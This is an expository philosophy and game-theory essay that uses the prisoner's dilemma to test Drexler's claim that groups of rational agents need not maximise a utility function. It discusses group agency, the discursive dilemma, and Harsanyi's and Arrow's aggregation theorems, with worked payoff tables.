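# Why two utility-maximising agents need not form a utility-maximising group: the prisoner's dilemma as a test case

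## The prisoner's dilemma and the claim about groups

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each do what best serves their own preferences and end up with a result that both like less than another they could have reached. The dilemma belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), it is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners, in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the partner serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both keep silent, both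 get token sentences. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but when both confess, both do worse than if both had kept silent.

The prisoner's dilemma looks like a counterexample to the claim that if every member of a group is good at getting what they want, the group as a whole must be good at getting something too. This claim can seem obvious because people speak of what a family wants or what a country is trying to do, as if the group were one agent with its own aims. It takes some care, though, to say exactly what the game is a counterexample to.

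### The payoff table

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In the simplest kind, only the order of the numbers matters. If someone prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, the utilities can be 3, 2 and 1. They can equally well be 7,326; 12.6; and −1,000,000, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*.

When outcomes are uncertain, a ranking of them is not enough to determine a choice, because a person may have to weigh a small chance of something very good against a certainty of something middling. An expected-utility maximiser picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as an expected-utility maximiser for some utility function. The relative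 sizes of the gaps between utilities are now meaningful, but the zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, much as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling all of one person's utilities and adding seven to each does not change that person's preferences.

In the version of the dilemma used below, each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D) without knowing what the other has done. Each cell gives player 1's utility first.

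| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four outcomes are CC, CD, DC and DD, with player 1's act first.

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A player's best response is the act that gives them the most, given what the others do, so defecting is player 1's best response whatever player 2 does. Because defecting gives player 1 strictly more in both cases, game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating.

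Defecting has higher expected utility for player 1 even when player 1 is unsure what player 2 will do. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will cooperate with probability *q*, whatever player 1 does. The expected utility of cooperating is then 3*q*, and that of defecting is 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + *q*, which is at least 1. Player 2 faces the same payoffs, so both defect (DD).

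DD is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of acts in which each player's act is a best response to the other's. Either player gains 2 by switching from CC, and the lone cooperator gains 1 by switching from CD or DC. A player who switches alone from DD loses 1.

CC gives both players 3, while DD gives them 1. An outcome is Pareto-dominated when another available outcome is better for some member and worse for none, and DD is the only one of the four that is. In CD and DC, one player already has 5 and would lose by moving to any other outcome, and no outcome improves on CC for one player without making the other worse off. So two players who each choose their dominant strategy, defection, end up in the only outcome that both would prefer to leave. Randomising between outcomes can't beat CC for both players either. A fair coin toss between CD and DC, for example, is worth 2.5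 to each.

This result needs few assumptions. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs, and nobody has to compare one player's utilities with the other's. Letting the players talk first does not help unless something enforces what they agree, since a player who trusts the other's promise does best by breaking their own. Letting them move in turn does not help either. If player 2 moves after seeing player 1's act, player 2 plays D whether player 1 played C (getting 5 rather than 3) or D (getting 1 rather than 0). Player 1, foreseeing this, also plays D, to get 1 rather than 0.

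### What the numbers have to include

Each player's payoffs represent everything that player cares about. If player 1 cares how player 2 fares, player 1's payoffs already include that concern. The argument therefore applies to unselfish players too, contrary to the common objection that decent people would cooperate.

The confusion comes partly from examples that use money. Schwarz, in *Iterated prisoner dilemmas*, distinguishes a "monetary" dilemma, where the payoffs in dollars fit the dilemma's pattern, from a "true" one, where the payoffs in utility do. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, similarly distinguishes a "game protocol", which consists of the rules and material rewards, from a game, which also includes the players' preferences.

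Suppose the numbers in the table are dollars, and each player's utility is their own dollars plus some fraction of the other player's. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) trace this approach to the economist Francis Edgeworth in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

| Weight on the other's dollars | Each player in CC | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Each player in DD | What a player does best to do |
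|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Defect |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | The opposite of the other player |
| 0.8 | 5.4 | 5 | 4 | 1.8 | Cooperate |

The players are still in a prisoner's dilemma if the weight is below one quarter. Above two thirds, cooperating strictly dominates, so the dilemma is gone even though the dollar payoffs haven't changed.

Something like this probably happens in laboratories. Charness and his co-authors had 348 people make a single anonymous choice for real money. A lone defector got $7, a lone cooperator $1, and two defectors $2 each. The experimenters varied what two cooperators got, from $3 to $6 each, and the share of people who cooperated rose with it, from 23 percent to 34, 51 and then 60 percent. Many people cooperated even though defecting always earned more dollars. This refutes the reasoning above only if people care about nothing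 except their own dollars. Weibull complains that experimenters usually assume their subjects' preferences instead of measuring them, so a surprising result could mean either that the assumed preferences were wrong or that the subjects weren't rational.

Concern for others does not always remove the dilemma, either. The encyclopedia's game theory entry describes two saints, one of whom wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other the children of Bogotá. An aid agency will give most if both nominate the same city, less if each nominates the other's city, and least if each nominates her own. Each saint does better for her children by nominating her own city, whatever the other does, so they end up with the smallest donation even though neither is selfish.

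Theorists disagree about how closely payoffs are tied to choices. The game theorist Ken Binmore takes payoffs to summarise what a player would choose, so if a player cooperates, the game was not a prisoner's dilemma. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, therefore finds the analysis trivial and is puzzled that anyone resists it. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, agrees that the players defect but rejects Binmore's reason. Lehtinen argues that choices made in a game cannot define its payoffs, because the players never get to choose among all the outcomes. Each player chooses only an act, and the outcome also depends on the other player's act. Both players would choose CC over DD if offered the two directly, but the game does not give them that choice.

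Lehtinen seems right about this, and the point applies to groups as well as to payoffs. Both players prefer CC to DD, but nobody in the game can act on that preference. The pair "chooses" DD only in the sense that two separate acts produce it.

### Drexler's claim

K. Eric Drexler made the general claim about groups in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He was objecting to a habit, in informal discussions of AI safety, of treating a system of many rational AI agents as one large agent with its own utility function. He thought this led people to overlook some useful possibilities, such as having one AI system propose a plan and a rival system criticise it. He points out that the two systems' failure to cooperate is an advantage to the client who set them up.

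The claim is the heading of his section 6.7, "Systems composed of rational agents need not maximize a utility function". The wording is stronger in the summary at the start of the chapter, where such systems need not maximise "any utility function at all". Because both versions use "need not", one example is enough to make the claim true, and the claim implies nothing about how often groups behave this way.

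Drexler gives two grounds in a single sentence, and they are worth pulling apart because they support different conclusions.

One ground for the claim is that "there is no canonical way to aggregate utilities over agents", because the units of utility are arbitrary. If we add the two players' utilities in the payoff table, CC has the highest total at 6, against 5 for CD and DC and 2 for DD. Multiplying all of player 1's utilities by ten leaves player 1's preferences unchanged, but the totals become 33 for CC, 5 for CD, 50 for DC and 11 for DD. The highest total is now the outcome where player 1 exploits player 2. The players' preferences don't determine which set of totals to use.

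That makes it hard to derive a group's utility function from those of its members, but it does not show that the group has none. A couple might settle on some weighting of their interests, for bad reasons or for no reason, and stick to it. They would then be maximising a utility function, even if its weights looked arbitrary to others.

The other ground is that interacting rational agents "need not achieve even Pareto optimality". They may end in an outcome that is Pareto-dominated, meaning that another available outcome is better for at least one of them and worse for none. Drexler names no particular game here, but the prisoner's dilemma is the textbook case. This argument doesn't depend on adding up utilities, so it would hold even if we had a perfect method for adding them. The word "even" is apt because Pareto optimality is about the least one could ask of an agent acting on behalf of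 two people, since it requires only that the agent not choose a Pareto-dominated outcome. Most of the case for the claim rests on this ground, which the rest of the argument has to spell out.

Drexler adds an objection that he considers even more fundamental. Someone dealing with several agents can talk to one of them and leave out its competitor, but a model that treats them as a single entity rules this out from the start. This objection concerns what the single-agent model omits. It would apply equally to two players who always reached CC, so it does not help decide whether a pair maximises anything.

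### The argument in steps

Applied to the payoff table, the Pareto ground becomes a short argument, and each step has something in it that a critic could dispute.

1. Each player is rational, meaning that each maximises expected utility as the table gives it. A critic could say that there is more to rationality than this, or that few actual pairs have these payoffs.
2. Rational players in a prisoner's dilemma defect. Some decision theorists deny this for players who know that they reason alike.
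3. The pair therefore yields DD. This depends on the composition rule, the arrangement that turns the members' separate choices into a joint act: under an enforceable contract the same two players could yield CC.
4. A maximiser for the pair would not choose DD. This assumes both that such a maximiser would have CC open to it and that its utility function would rank CC above DD because both members do.
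5. So the pair is not such a maximiser. A critic can accept this and still deny that the pair maximises nothing, since some utility function fits any agent that acts only once, as Drexler himself grants.

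## What it means for a group to maximise a utility function

"The pair maximises a utility function" can mean at least three things, and the argument from the prisoner's dilemma works better for some of these meanings than for others.

On what I'll call the *bare-fit* reading, a pair maximises a utility function if the outcomes can be numbered so that the pair always ends up at the highest number available. The *Pareto* reading also requires the function to rank one outcome above another whenever every member does. On the *agency* reading, the pair has goals and beliefs of its own and acts on them, much as a person does. These readings are easy to confuse. For example, "the firm maximises profit" might mean that profit is a good guide to the firm's decisions, or that the firm itself has profit as a goal.

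### One choice always fits some function

Suppose the pair plays once and both defect (DD). The pair has then maximised the utility function that assigns 1 to DD and 0 to the other three outcomes. We could construct such a function for any outcome, so we learn nothing about the pair by finding one that fits a single choice.

Daniel Dewey gave a general version of the trick in an early draft of *Learning what to value* (2011), a paper about giving goals to AI systems. If some rule determines each of an agent's acts from everything that has happened to it so far, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to any whole history in which every act follows the rule, and 0 to all others. An agent that maximises this function will do what the original agent does. Dewey concluded that maximisers as a class have no characteristic behaviour, because every agent can be described as a maximiser.

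The proof is sound, but the function adds nothing to what we already knew about the agent. To find out which act gets the 1, you first have to work out what the original agent would do, which already settles the choice. One could still defend this construction as a genuine maximiser, since it assigns a value to each possible act and then performs the best one.

The proof also depends on a broad definition of an outcome. Suppose someone picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. No function on fruits fits these choices, because the apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana than the cherry, and the cherry than the apple. But a function can fit them if it assigns numbers to each fruit *together with what else was in the bowl*. So the claim has content only if we say what the outcomes are before looking at the choices.

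### What gives the claim content

Once the outcomes are fixed, a long enough series of choices can rule out every utility function. Four outcomes form six pairs. An agent can pick one outcome from each pair in 64 ways, and only 24 of them fit a ranking of the four. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion ways to choose, and about 3.6 million of them fit a ranking. Fitting a ranking of ten outcomes is therefore a serious test, since only about one in ten million ways to choose passes it.

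*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI systems, describes a test of this kind. Seror gave roughly forty AI models structured moral dilemmas and checked whether each model's choices were free of circles like the one with the fruit, and whether they stayed stable when the questions varied. At least one model from each major provider behaved as if it were optimising a fairly stable moral utility function. Unlike Dewey's result, this could have come out otherwise. It shows only that a function of a certain kind fits the models' choices, not that the models have moral goals.

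The simplicity of the utility function also matters. A ranking of ten outcomes lists only ten items but accounts for 45 pairwise choices. Dewey's function has to specify the right act for every possible history, so it is no shorter than a full description of the agent.

The function that gives DD the value 1 also predicts badly. Suppose the authorities fine anyone who defects 3 units of utility. A lone defector now gets 2 and two defectors get −2 each, while the payoffs for cooperating stay the same. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does (3 rather than 2, or 0 rather than −2), so the pair ends at CC. Anyone who knew the players' preferences could have predicted this, but the function still predicts DD. We could patch it by treating "CC with fines in force" as a new outcome worth 1, but we would only know to do so after seeing what happened. Other functions for the pair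 are less arbitrary, including one called a potential, which tracks each player's gain from switching acts.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used prediction to test whether something is an agent. Taking the "intentional stance" towards a system means assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. Predicting its next move from its circuits would be hopeless, but a decent player can often do it by assuming that the machine wants to win. According to Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* (2019), the stance is justified only if it gives predictive power that no other strategy provides. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* uses much the same test for agents composed of other agents. The defecting pair seems to fail this test, because the two players' own preferences already predict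 everything the pair does.

### Functions that respect shared preferences

The Pareto reading rules out some behaviour even when the group makes only a single choice. The four outcomes of the dilemma give six pairwise comparisons, and the players agree on only one of them, that CC is better than DD. A Pareto-respecting utility function must therefore rank CC above DD, but it can otherwise rank the outcomes in any order. If the pair ends at DD when CC was available, it has not maximised any such function.

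This is a weak requirement that doesn't guarantee fairness, for instance. Player 1's own utility function is Pareto-respecting, because whenever both players prefer one outcome to another, player 1 does. John Harsanyi's theorem allows only weighted sums of the members' utilities, but it needs further assumptions about gambles.

The Pareto condition makes a utility function for the pair respect the members' preferences, because people who treat a couple or a country as one agent usually mean an agent that acts on its members' behalf. Without the condition, the prosecutor's utility function could count as the pair's. In Tucker's story, the prosecutor presumably wants two confessions more than anything else the prisoners could do. The prisoners' choices fit the prosecutor's utility function because the prosecutor arranged the offers, so in a sense the prisoners maximise it.

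### Groups with goals and beliefs of their own

The best-known defence of the agency reading is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. On their account, an agent has representational states, which depict how things are, and motivational states, which specify how things should be, and it acts on the two together. In a person, these are beliefs and desires. List and Pettit define such states by their function, so a committee could have them without a brain. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List says that good social science often has to ascribe such states to groups, though he and Pettit hold that group agency has "individualistic" foundations.

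They also require a degree of rationality. A group's attitudes should be consistent with one another, its beliefs should fit the facts as far as possible, and it must have members who can act on its behalf.

Being consistent is harder for a group than it sounds. Suppose a council of three will repair a bridge if it is unsafe and the repair is affordable.

| | Is the bridge unsafe? | Is repair affordable? | Are both true? |
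|---|---|---|---|
| **Member A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Member B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Member C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The council could avoid it by voting only on the two premises and accepting whatever follows, but then it would repair the bridge although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Or it could vote only on the conclusion and leave the bridge alone, but then it would have no settled view about which premise is false. List and Pettit think that a group which follows the first procedure is an agent in its own right, because we cannot simply infer its beliefs from those of its members.

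A procedure of this kind can even commit a group to a conclusion every member rejects. Moen borrows an example from Franz Dietrich and List in which one subgroup decides whether *p* is true and another decides whether *p* implies *q*. The first subgroup accepts *p* but denies the implication, while the second accepts the implication but denies *p*. Everyone rejects *q*, yet the group accepts both premises and so concludes *q*. This looks like a counterpart of DD for beliefs. It also suggests that the agency reading doesn't imply the Pareto reading, because a group agent that can hold a belief all its members reject could presumably also have a goal none of them shares.

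Pettit has also proposed a way to tell real group agents from pretenders. In his chapter *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, he distinguishes evidence of how a system deals with its impersonal environment from evidence of how it deals with other people. He argues that for groups, only the second kind can settle the matter in practice. Every group agent we recognise can make contracts and commitments with others, whereas a pretender is a front for the individuals behind it. Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency: flexible pursuit of purposes, the acquiescence of individuals, authorising a voice for the group, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment.

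The two prisoners have almost no means of deciding or acting as a group. Nobody speaks for the pair, so the prosecutor has to make each prisoner a separate offer in a separate cell. Even if one prisoner claimed to speak for both, nothing would hold the other to what was agreed.

It is less clear how a set of people gets from this condition to being an agent. Pettit says they do it by undertaking to reason at the collective level. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling, since it is hard to see how a collective could undertake anything without already being an agent. One reply is that the individuals take this step, each intending to take part in a common system. I think this removes much of the mystery, although players in a prisoner's dilemma would still need some reason to keep to the system once they had set it up.

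### What if the members lie?

Moen objects to List and Pettit that members often have reason to misreport their beliefs. In the council example, if the council votes on the premises and everyone is honest, it repairs the bridge, which B opposes. So B, who thinks the bridge is unsafe, votes that it is safe. The council then holds, by two votes to one, that the bridge is safe and doesn't repair it, even though two of its three members think it is unsafe.

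Moen's example is a political party with three members, all of whom believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them don't want the party to support cutting emissions, so they vote against a proposition they believe, and the party officially denies what every member accepts. We could explain this result by looking at the members' aims, but we would get it wrong if we treated the party as a rational agent responding to evidence. Moen concludes that we should often treat such a group as a collection of agents, which makes the idea of a group agent redundant.

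The example is weaker than it looks, because the same two members also reject the claim that, if emissions cause warming, the party should support cuts. Honest votes would therefore have blocked the policy anyway. Moen answers that the lie gives them extra protection in case others change their votes, but B has a stronger motive to lie on the council, where the lie changes the result.

List and Pettit knew about the problem and proposed making the group's procedure "incentive compatible", meaning that no member can get a group judgment they like better by lying. They show that a procedure has this property if it decides each proposition only by the votes on that proposition, and if extra support for a proposition can never turn a yes into a no. When propositions are logically connected, though, the procedures that reliably meet both conditions are dictatorial or override unanimous votes.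 The other route is to get members to care more about the reasons for a decision than about the decision itself, but List and Pettit admit that it is difficult to see how to do this.

Moen is right that this leaves group agency resting on an idealisation. But the charge of redundancy holds only if the intentional stance fails often enough to stop being useful, and Moen constructs examples of failure without measuring how often real groups behave like them. An outsider who doesn't know the council members might still predict most of the council's decisions by treating it as a body that wants safe bridges and has a limited budget. Moen (2023) argues against List and Pettit's realism again in *Groups as fictional agents*, while Pettit denies that group agents are mere fictions.

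### The same people under different rules

The council's verdict depended on its voting procedure as well as on its members' opinions. Something similar is true of the two players. Until somebody names the composition rule that joins their choices, "the aggregate of these two players" is an incomplete description. With the payoffs unchanged, different rules give different results:

| Composition rule | Outcome | Payoffs | Does a Pareto-respecting function fit? |
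|---|---|---|---|
| Each player chooses independently | DD | 1, 1 | No |
| The players sign an enforceable contract | CC | 3, 3 | Yes |
| Player 1 decides both acts | DC | 5, 0 | Yes |
| Player 2 decides both acts | CD | 0, 5 | Yes |

The contract leads to CC because CC is the only alternative to DD that both players would agree to. Under a contract for DC, player 2 would get 0, but would get 1 by refusing to sign.

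A contract or a dictator turns the dilemma into a different game, but the people and their preferences over the four outcomes stay the same. We therefore can't infer from those preferences alone what the pair will do or whether it maximises anything.

A good outcome also does not make the pair an agent. Moen's summary of group-agent realism excludes groups under a dictator because their goals are just the dictator's goals. A contract to cooperate once settles a single joint act, but it gives the pair no way to form beliefs and no goal to pursue when circumstances change. Formal tests using causal models try to distinguish agents from non-agents more exactly.

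### What this does to the argument

The argument's first two steps, that each player is rational and that rational players defect, are about individuals, so the choice of reading doesn't affect them. The third, that the pair yields DD, is true if the players choose independently and false under the other rules in the table. The fourth, that a maximiser for the pair would not choose DD, is true on some readings but not others.

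On the bare-fit reading, the fourth step is false, because a maximiser of the function that gives DD the value 1 would choose DD. A single play of the game therefore does not support Drexler's stronger claim that a system of rational agents need not maximise "any utility function at all".

On the Pareto reading, the fourth step is true if CC counts as an option for the pair, and the conclusion follows. The defecting pair does not maximise any function that ranks one outcome above another whenever both members prefer it.

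The fourth step is doubtful on the agency reading, because a group agent might have goals that its members don't share. The conclusion is still true of two players who choose independently, because they have no joint beliefs or goals to act on. It would be true even if they cooperated. Two players who each put a weight of 0.8 on the other's dollars would both cooperate, but they still wouldn't be a group agent.

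## Why no weighting of the players' interests selects mutual defection

Both players prefer CC to DD, so any Pareto-respecting utility function also ranks CC above DD and cannot have its maximum at DD while CC is available.

The proof never adds or compares the two players' utilities, so it would hold even if the numbers represented only the order of each player's preferences. It also covers functions that don't weight the players' interests, such as the minimum of the two utilities or their product. The minimum is 3 at CC, 1 at DD, and 0 at CD and DC. The product is 9 at CC, 1 at DD, and 0 at CD and DC, so both functions are highest at CC.

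Ruling out DD still leaves many possible rankings. Of the 24 ways to rank the four outcomes without ties, 12 put CC above DD, including some headed by CC, some by CD and some by DC. To narrow them down, we need an assumption about how the pair handles risk.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi assumed that the group, like its members, maximises expected utility. He proved that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

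The theorem is about lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too. Everyone attaches the same probabilities to a given lottery, and the theorem can fail for members with different beliefs. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms for ranking lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other.
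- Transitivity: if *p* is at least as good as *q*, and *q* at least as good as *r*, then *p* is at least as good as *r*.
- Independence: if *p* is better than *q*, it stays better when we mix the same chance of a third lottery into both.
- Continuity: if *p* is better than *q* and *q* better than *r*, then some gamble between *p* and *r* is better than *q*, and some other gamble between them is worse.

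Suppose that each member's preferences satisfy these axioms, and that the group's do too. Suppose also that whenever every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group does as well, and that the group strictly prefers it if at least one member does. Then we can write the group's utility function as

*W* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ + *k*

Here each member maximises the expected value of its own utility function *U*, each weight *w* is positive, and the constant *k* does not affect any choice.

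This Pareto condition, known as Strong Pareto, is slightly stronger than the one in the proof about DD. It gives every member some weight, whereas the weaker condition allows one player's weight to be zero, in which case the other player's utility function would count as the pair's.

Harsanyi used "social" preferences to mean one person's judgements about what is good for society, not the preferences of a group. But his proof doesn't depend on this, so it also applies to a committee or a married couple if the group has preferences that satisfy the axioms.

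### Why the group's utility has to be a sum

We can plot each outcome as a point, with player 1's utility on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical. CC is at (3, 3), CD at (0, 5), DC at (5, 0) and DD at (1, 1). A lottery's point is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' points, so a fair coin toss between CC and DD is at (2, 2). The points for all possible lotteries fill the quadrilateral with these four outcomes as its corners and DD at the lower left. The quadrilateral is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

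If two lotteries share a point on the diagram, each player finds them equally good, so by the Pareto condition the group does too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the point. Because the group maximises expected utility, its utility for an even chance of two lotteries is halfway between its utilities for the two. The even chance is also halfway between them on the diagram, and uneven chances work the same way. So the group's utility changes at a constant rate along any straight line, which means it must be a weighted sum of the two coordinates, plus a constant.

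In the dilemma, the theorem comes down to a single equation. A three-quarters chance of CC and a one-quarter chance of DD is worth 2.5 to each player, since 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5. A fair toss between CD and DC is also worth 2.5 to each. Both players are indifferent between the two lotteries, so the pair must be as well:

3*W*(CC) + *W*(DD) = 2*W*(CD) + 2*W*(DC)

Every weighted sum of the players' utilities satisfies this equation, and any four numbers that satisfy it are a weighted sum plus a constant. The product of the players' utilities does not satisfy it, because the left side is 28 and the right side is 0. A pair that maximised the product's expected value would strictly prefer the lottery between CC and DD, although neither player does.

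The equation also eliminates half of the 12 rankings that put CC above DD. One casualty is the ranking DC, CD, CC, DD. An expected-utility maximiser with that ranking would prefer a fair toss between DC and CD, worth 2.5 to each player, to a certain CC, worth 3 to each. (A pair that values a coin toss for its fairness violates the independence axiom, so the theorem does not apply to it.)

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi's own proof tacitly assumed, roughly, that the members' individual outcomes could occur in any combination. That assumption fails in the dilemma, where no outcome gives both players 5. But Border proved the theorem without Harsanyi's implicit assumptions in *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985), using a geometrical argument about planes that separate convex sets.

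### Which outcome each weighting selects

Let *a* be player 1's share of the weight, so that the pair's utility is *a* times player 1's plus (1 − *a*) times player 2's. CC is worth 3 and DD is worth 1 whatever *a* is, because both players get the same payoff in each of these outcomes. DC is worth 5*a* and CD is worth 5(1 − *a*).

| Player 1's share of the weight | CC | CD | DC | DD | The pair picks |
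|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | CD |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | CD |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | CC or CD |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | CC |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | CC or DC |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | DC |

DC beats CC when 5*a* is more than 3, which means *a* is above 0.6. CD beats CC when *a* is below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the pair picks CC. It never picks DD, although DD does not always come last. When *a* is below 0.2, player 1's interests have so little weight that DD, where player 2 gets 1, ranks above DC, where player 2 gets 0.

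On the diagram, points that are equally good for the pair lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right, more steeply as *a* increases. The pair's choice is the last point of the figure that this line touches as it slides up and to the right. A line in that final position is called a supporting line. A shallow line last touches the figure at CD, a steep one at DC, and one of middling slope at CC. The last point can't be DD, because any downward-sloping line through (1, 1) has (3, 3) above it.

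We can also work backwards from an outcome to the weights that would select it. Diffractor's LessWrong post *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* explains that any point on the Pareto frontier, the set of points that no other available point dominates, can be interpreted as the maximum of some collective utility function. The point then tells us how much each person counts in that function. If the pair settles on CC, player 1's share of the weight must be between 0.4 and 0.6. If it settles on a gamble between CC and DC, the share must be exactly 0.6. If it ends at DD, no weights fit. As with any single choice, finding weights that fit doesn't prove that the pair was using them.

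### What happens if the Pareto condition covers only indifference

Harsanyi's original condition was weaker than Strong Pareto. It required only that the group be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. D'Aspremont and Mongin point out in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2008) that this condition allows negative weights in the sum.

A weighted sum can rank DD highest if its weights are negative. For example, minus the sum of the two players' utilities is −6 at CC, −5 at CD and DC, and −2 at DD. This function also satisfies the indifference condition, since two lotteries that are equally good for each player have the same total. In general, a weighted sum has its maximum at DD only if both weights are negative and neither is more than four times the size of the other.

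A function like this would suit an enemy of both players, and nobody acting for the pair would use it. Harsanyi remarked in a note that formally ruling out negative weights requires one more postulate, and Strong Pareto provides it. A pair with these negative weights still maximises expected utility, so consistency about risk gives it no reason to avoid DD. Its only reason is the requirement that it follow its members' preferences where they agree.

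### Where the weights come from

If a group already has preferences that satisfy the theorem's conditions, we can often recover its weights from them. D'Aspremont and Mongin show that the weights are unique, apart from their overall scale, if for each member there are two lotteries between which only that member has a preference. Our two players meet this condition. CC and a fair toss between CD and DD are both worth 3 to player 2, who is therefore indifferent between them. Player 1 prefers CC, because the toss is worth only 0.5 to player 1. The same holds with the players' roles reversed.

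If the group doesn't yet have preferences, its members' preferences do not supply the weights. Drexler raised this problem with units. Equal weights select CC on the original numbers. If we multiply player 1's utilities by ten, equal weights select DC, because they now give player 1 a share of about 0.91 on the old scale. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify how a unit of player 1's utility compares with a unit of player 2's. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves makes the same point about sums, which are not well defined if each person's utilities come from a separate ranking. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare directly adding goods measured this way to adding lengths and masses.

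The zero points, by contrast, don't need comparing. Adding 100 to all of player 1's utilities raises every outcome's total by the same amount, so it cannot affect the choice.

The symmetry of the payoff table shows only that the players' preferences follow the same pattern, so it does not make equal weights the natural choice. Harsanyi himself noted that even identical preferences among gambles do not fix the zero points and scales of people's utilities. Player 1 might be facing decades in prison and player 2 a few weekends, and the table could still contain the same numbers.

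Requiring impartiality doesn't help either. D'Aspremont and Mongin, building on Mongin (1994), show that equal weights follow if swapping the players' utility numbers never makes an outcome better or worse. This condition is reasonable if the numbers are already on a common scale, but otherwise we still have to decide which numbers to start with.

Harsanyi accepted that value judgements could influence the weights. He also drew an analogy with probability. Someone who decides consistently under uncertainty acts as if they assigned probabilities to the possibilities, even when they lack the evidence to do so objectively. Likewise, he argued, someone whose choices for society are rational and impartial acts as if they compared people's utilities. Philosophers still disagree about how the theorem relates to these comparisons. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, John Broome thought that the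 theorem presupposes them, and Richard Jeffrey thought that we can derive them from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Jacob Nebel, who rejects both claims.

Nebel's view seems right for our pair. A share of 0.5 describes how the pair trades one player's interests against the other's on the scales in the table. We can describe that trade without believing that player 1's gains are really as large as player 2's. On this view, though, the pair has no single utility function. It has a different one for each value of *a*, and choosing between them takes a further judgement about how much each player's interests count. We can reject DD without that judgement, because it scores lower than CC at every value of *a* from 0 to 1.

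Arrow's theorem is the counterpart of Harsanyi's for cases where we know only how a group's members rank the outcomes, not their attitudes to gambles. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that would turn any combination of members' rankings into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. He required the group to rank one outcome above another whenever every member does, and its ranking of any two outcomes to depend only on how the members rank those two. He also required that no member be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. With three or more outcomes, no rule meets all these conditions.

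Arrow's theorem is about rules that must work for every possible group, so it does not prove that groups have no preferences. Harsanyi's theorem concerns one group whose members' preferences are fixed. Arrow's theorem allows our two players to adopt one of the 12 rankings that put CC above DD and keep to it.

### Do the sums measure welfare?

Harsanyi thought that his theorem supported utilitarianism, which in its classical form holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), the economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it had to do with utilitarianism properly understood. The numbers in Harsanyi's sums come from preferences among lotteries, and Sen saw no obligation to measure how well someone's life goes by those numbers. If well-being is measured another way, a group that maximises the sum of utilities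 might not maximise total well-being.

The difference can affect which outcome a utilitarian would choose for our pair. Suppose that the players' well-being is comparable and that each player's utility is the square root of their well-being, an example Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use. Utilities of 5, 3, 1 and 0 then correspond to well-being of 25, 9, 1 and 0.

| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
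| **Total utility** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total well-being** | 18 | 25 | 25 | 2 |

Someone who adds up utilities picks CC. Someone who adds up well-being lets one player exploit the other.

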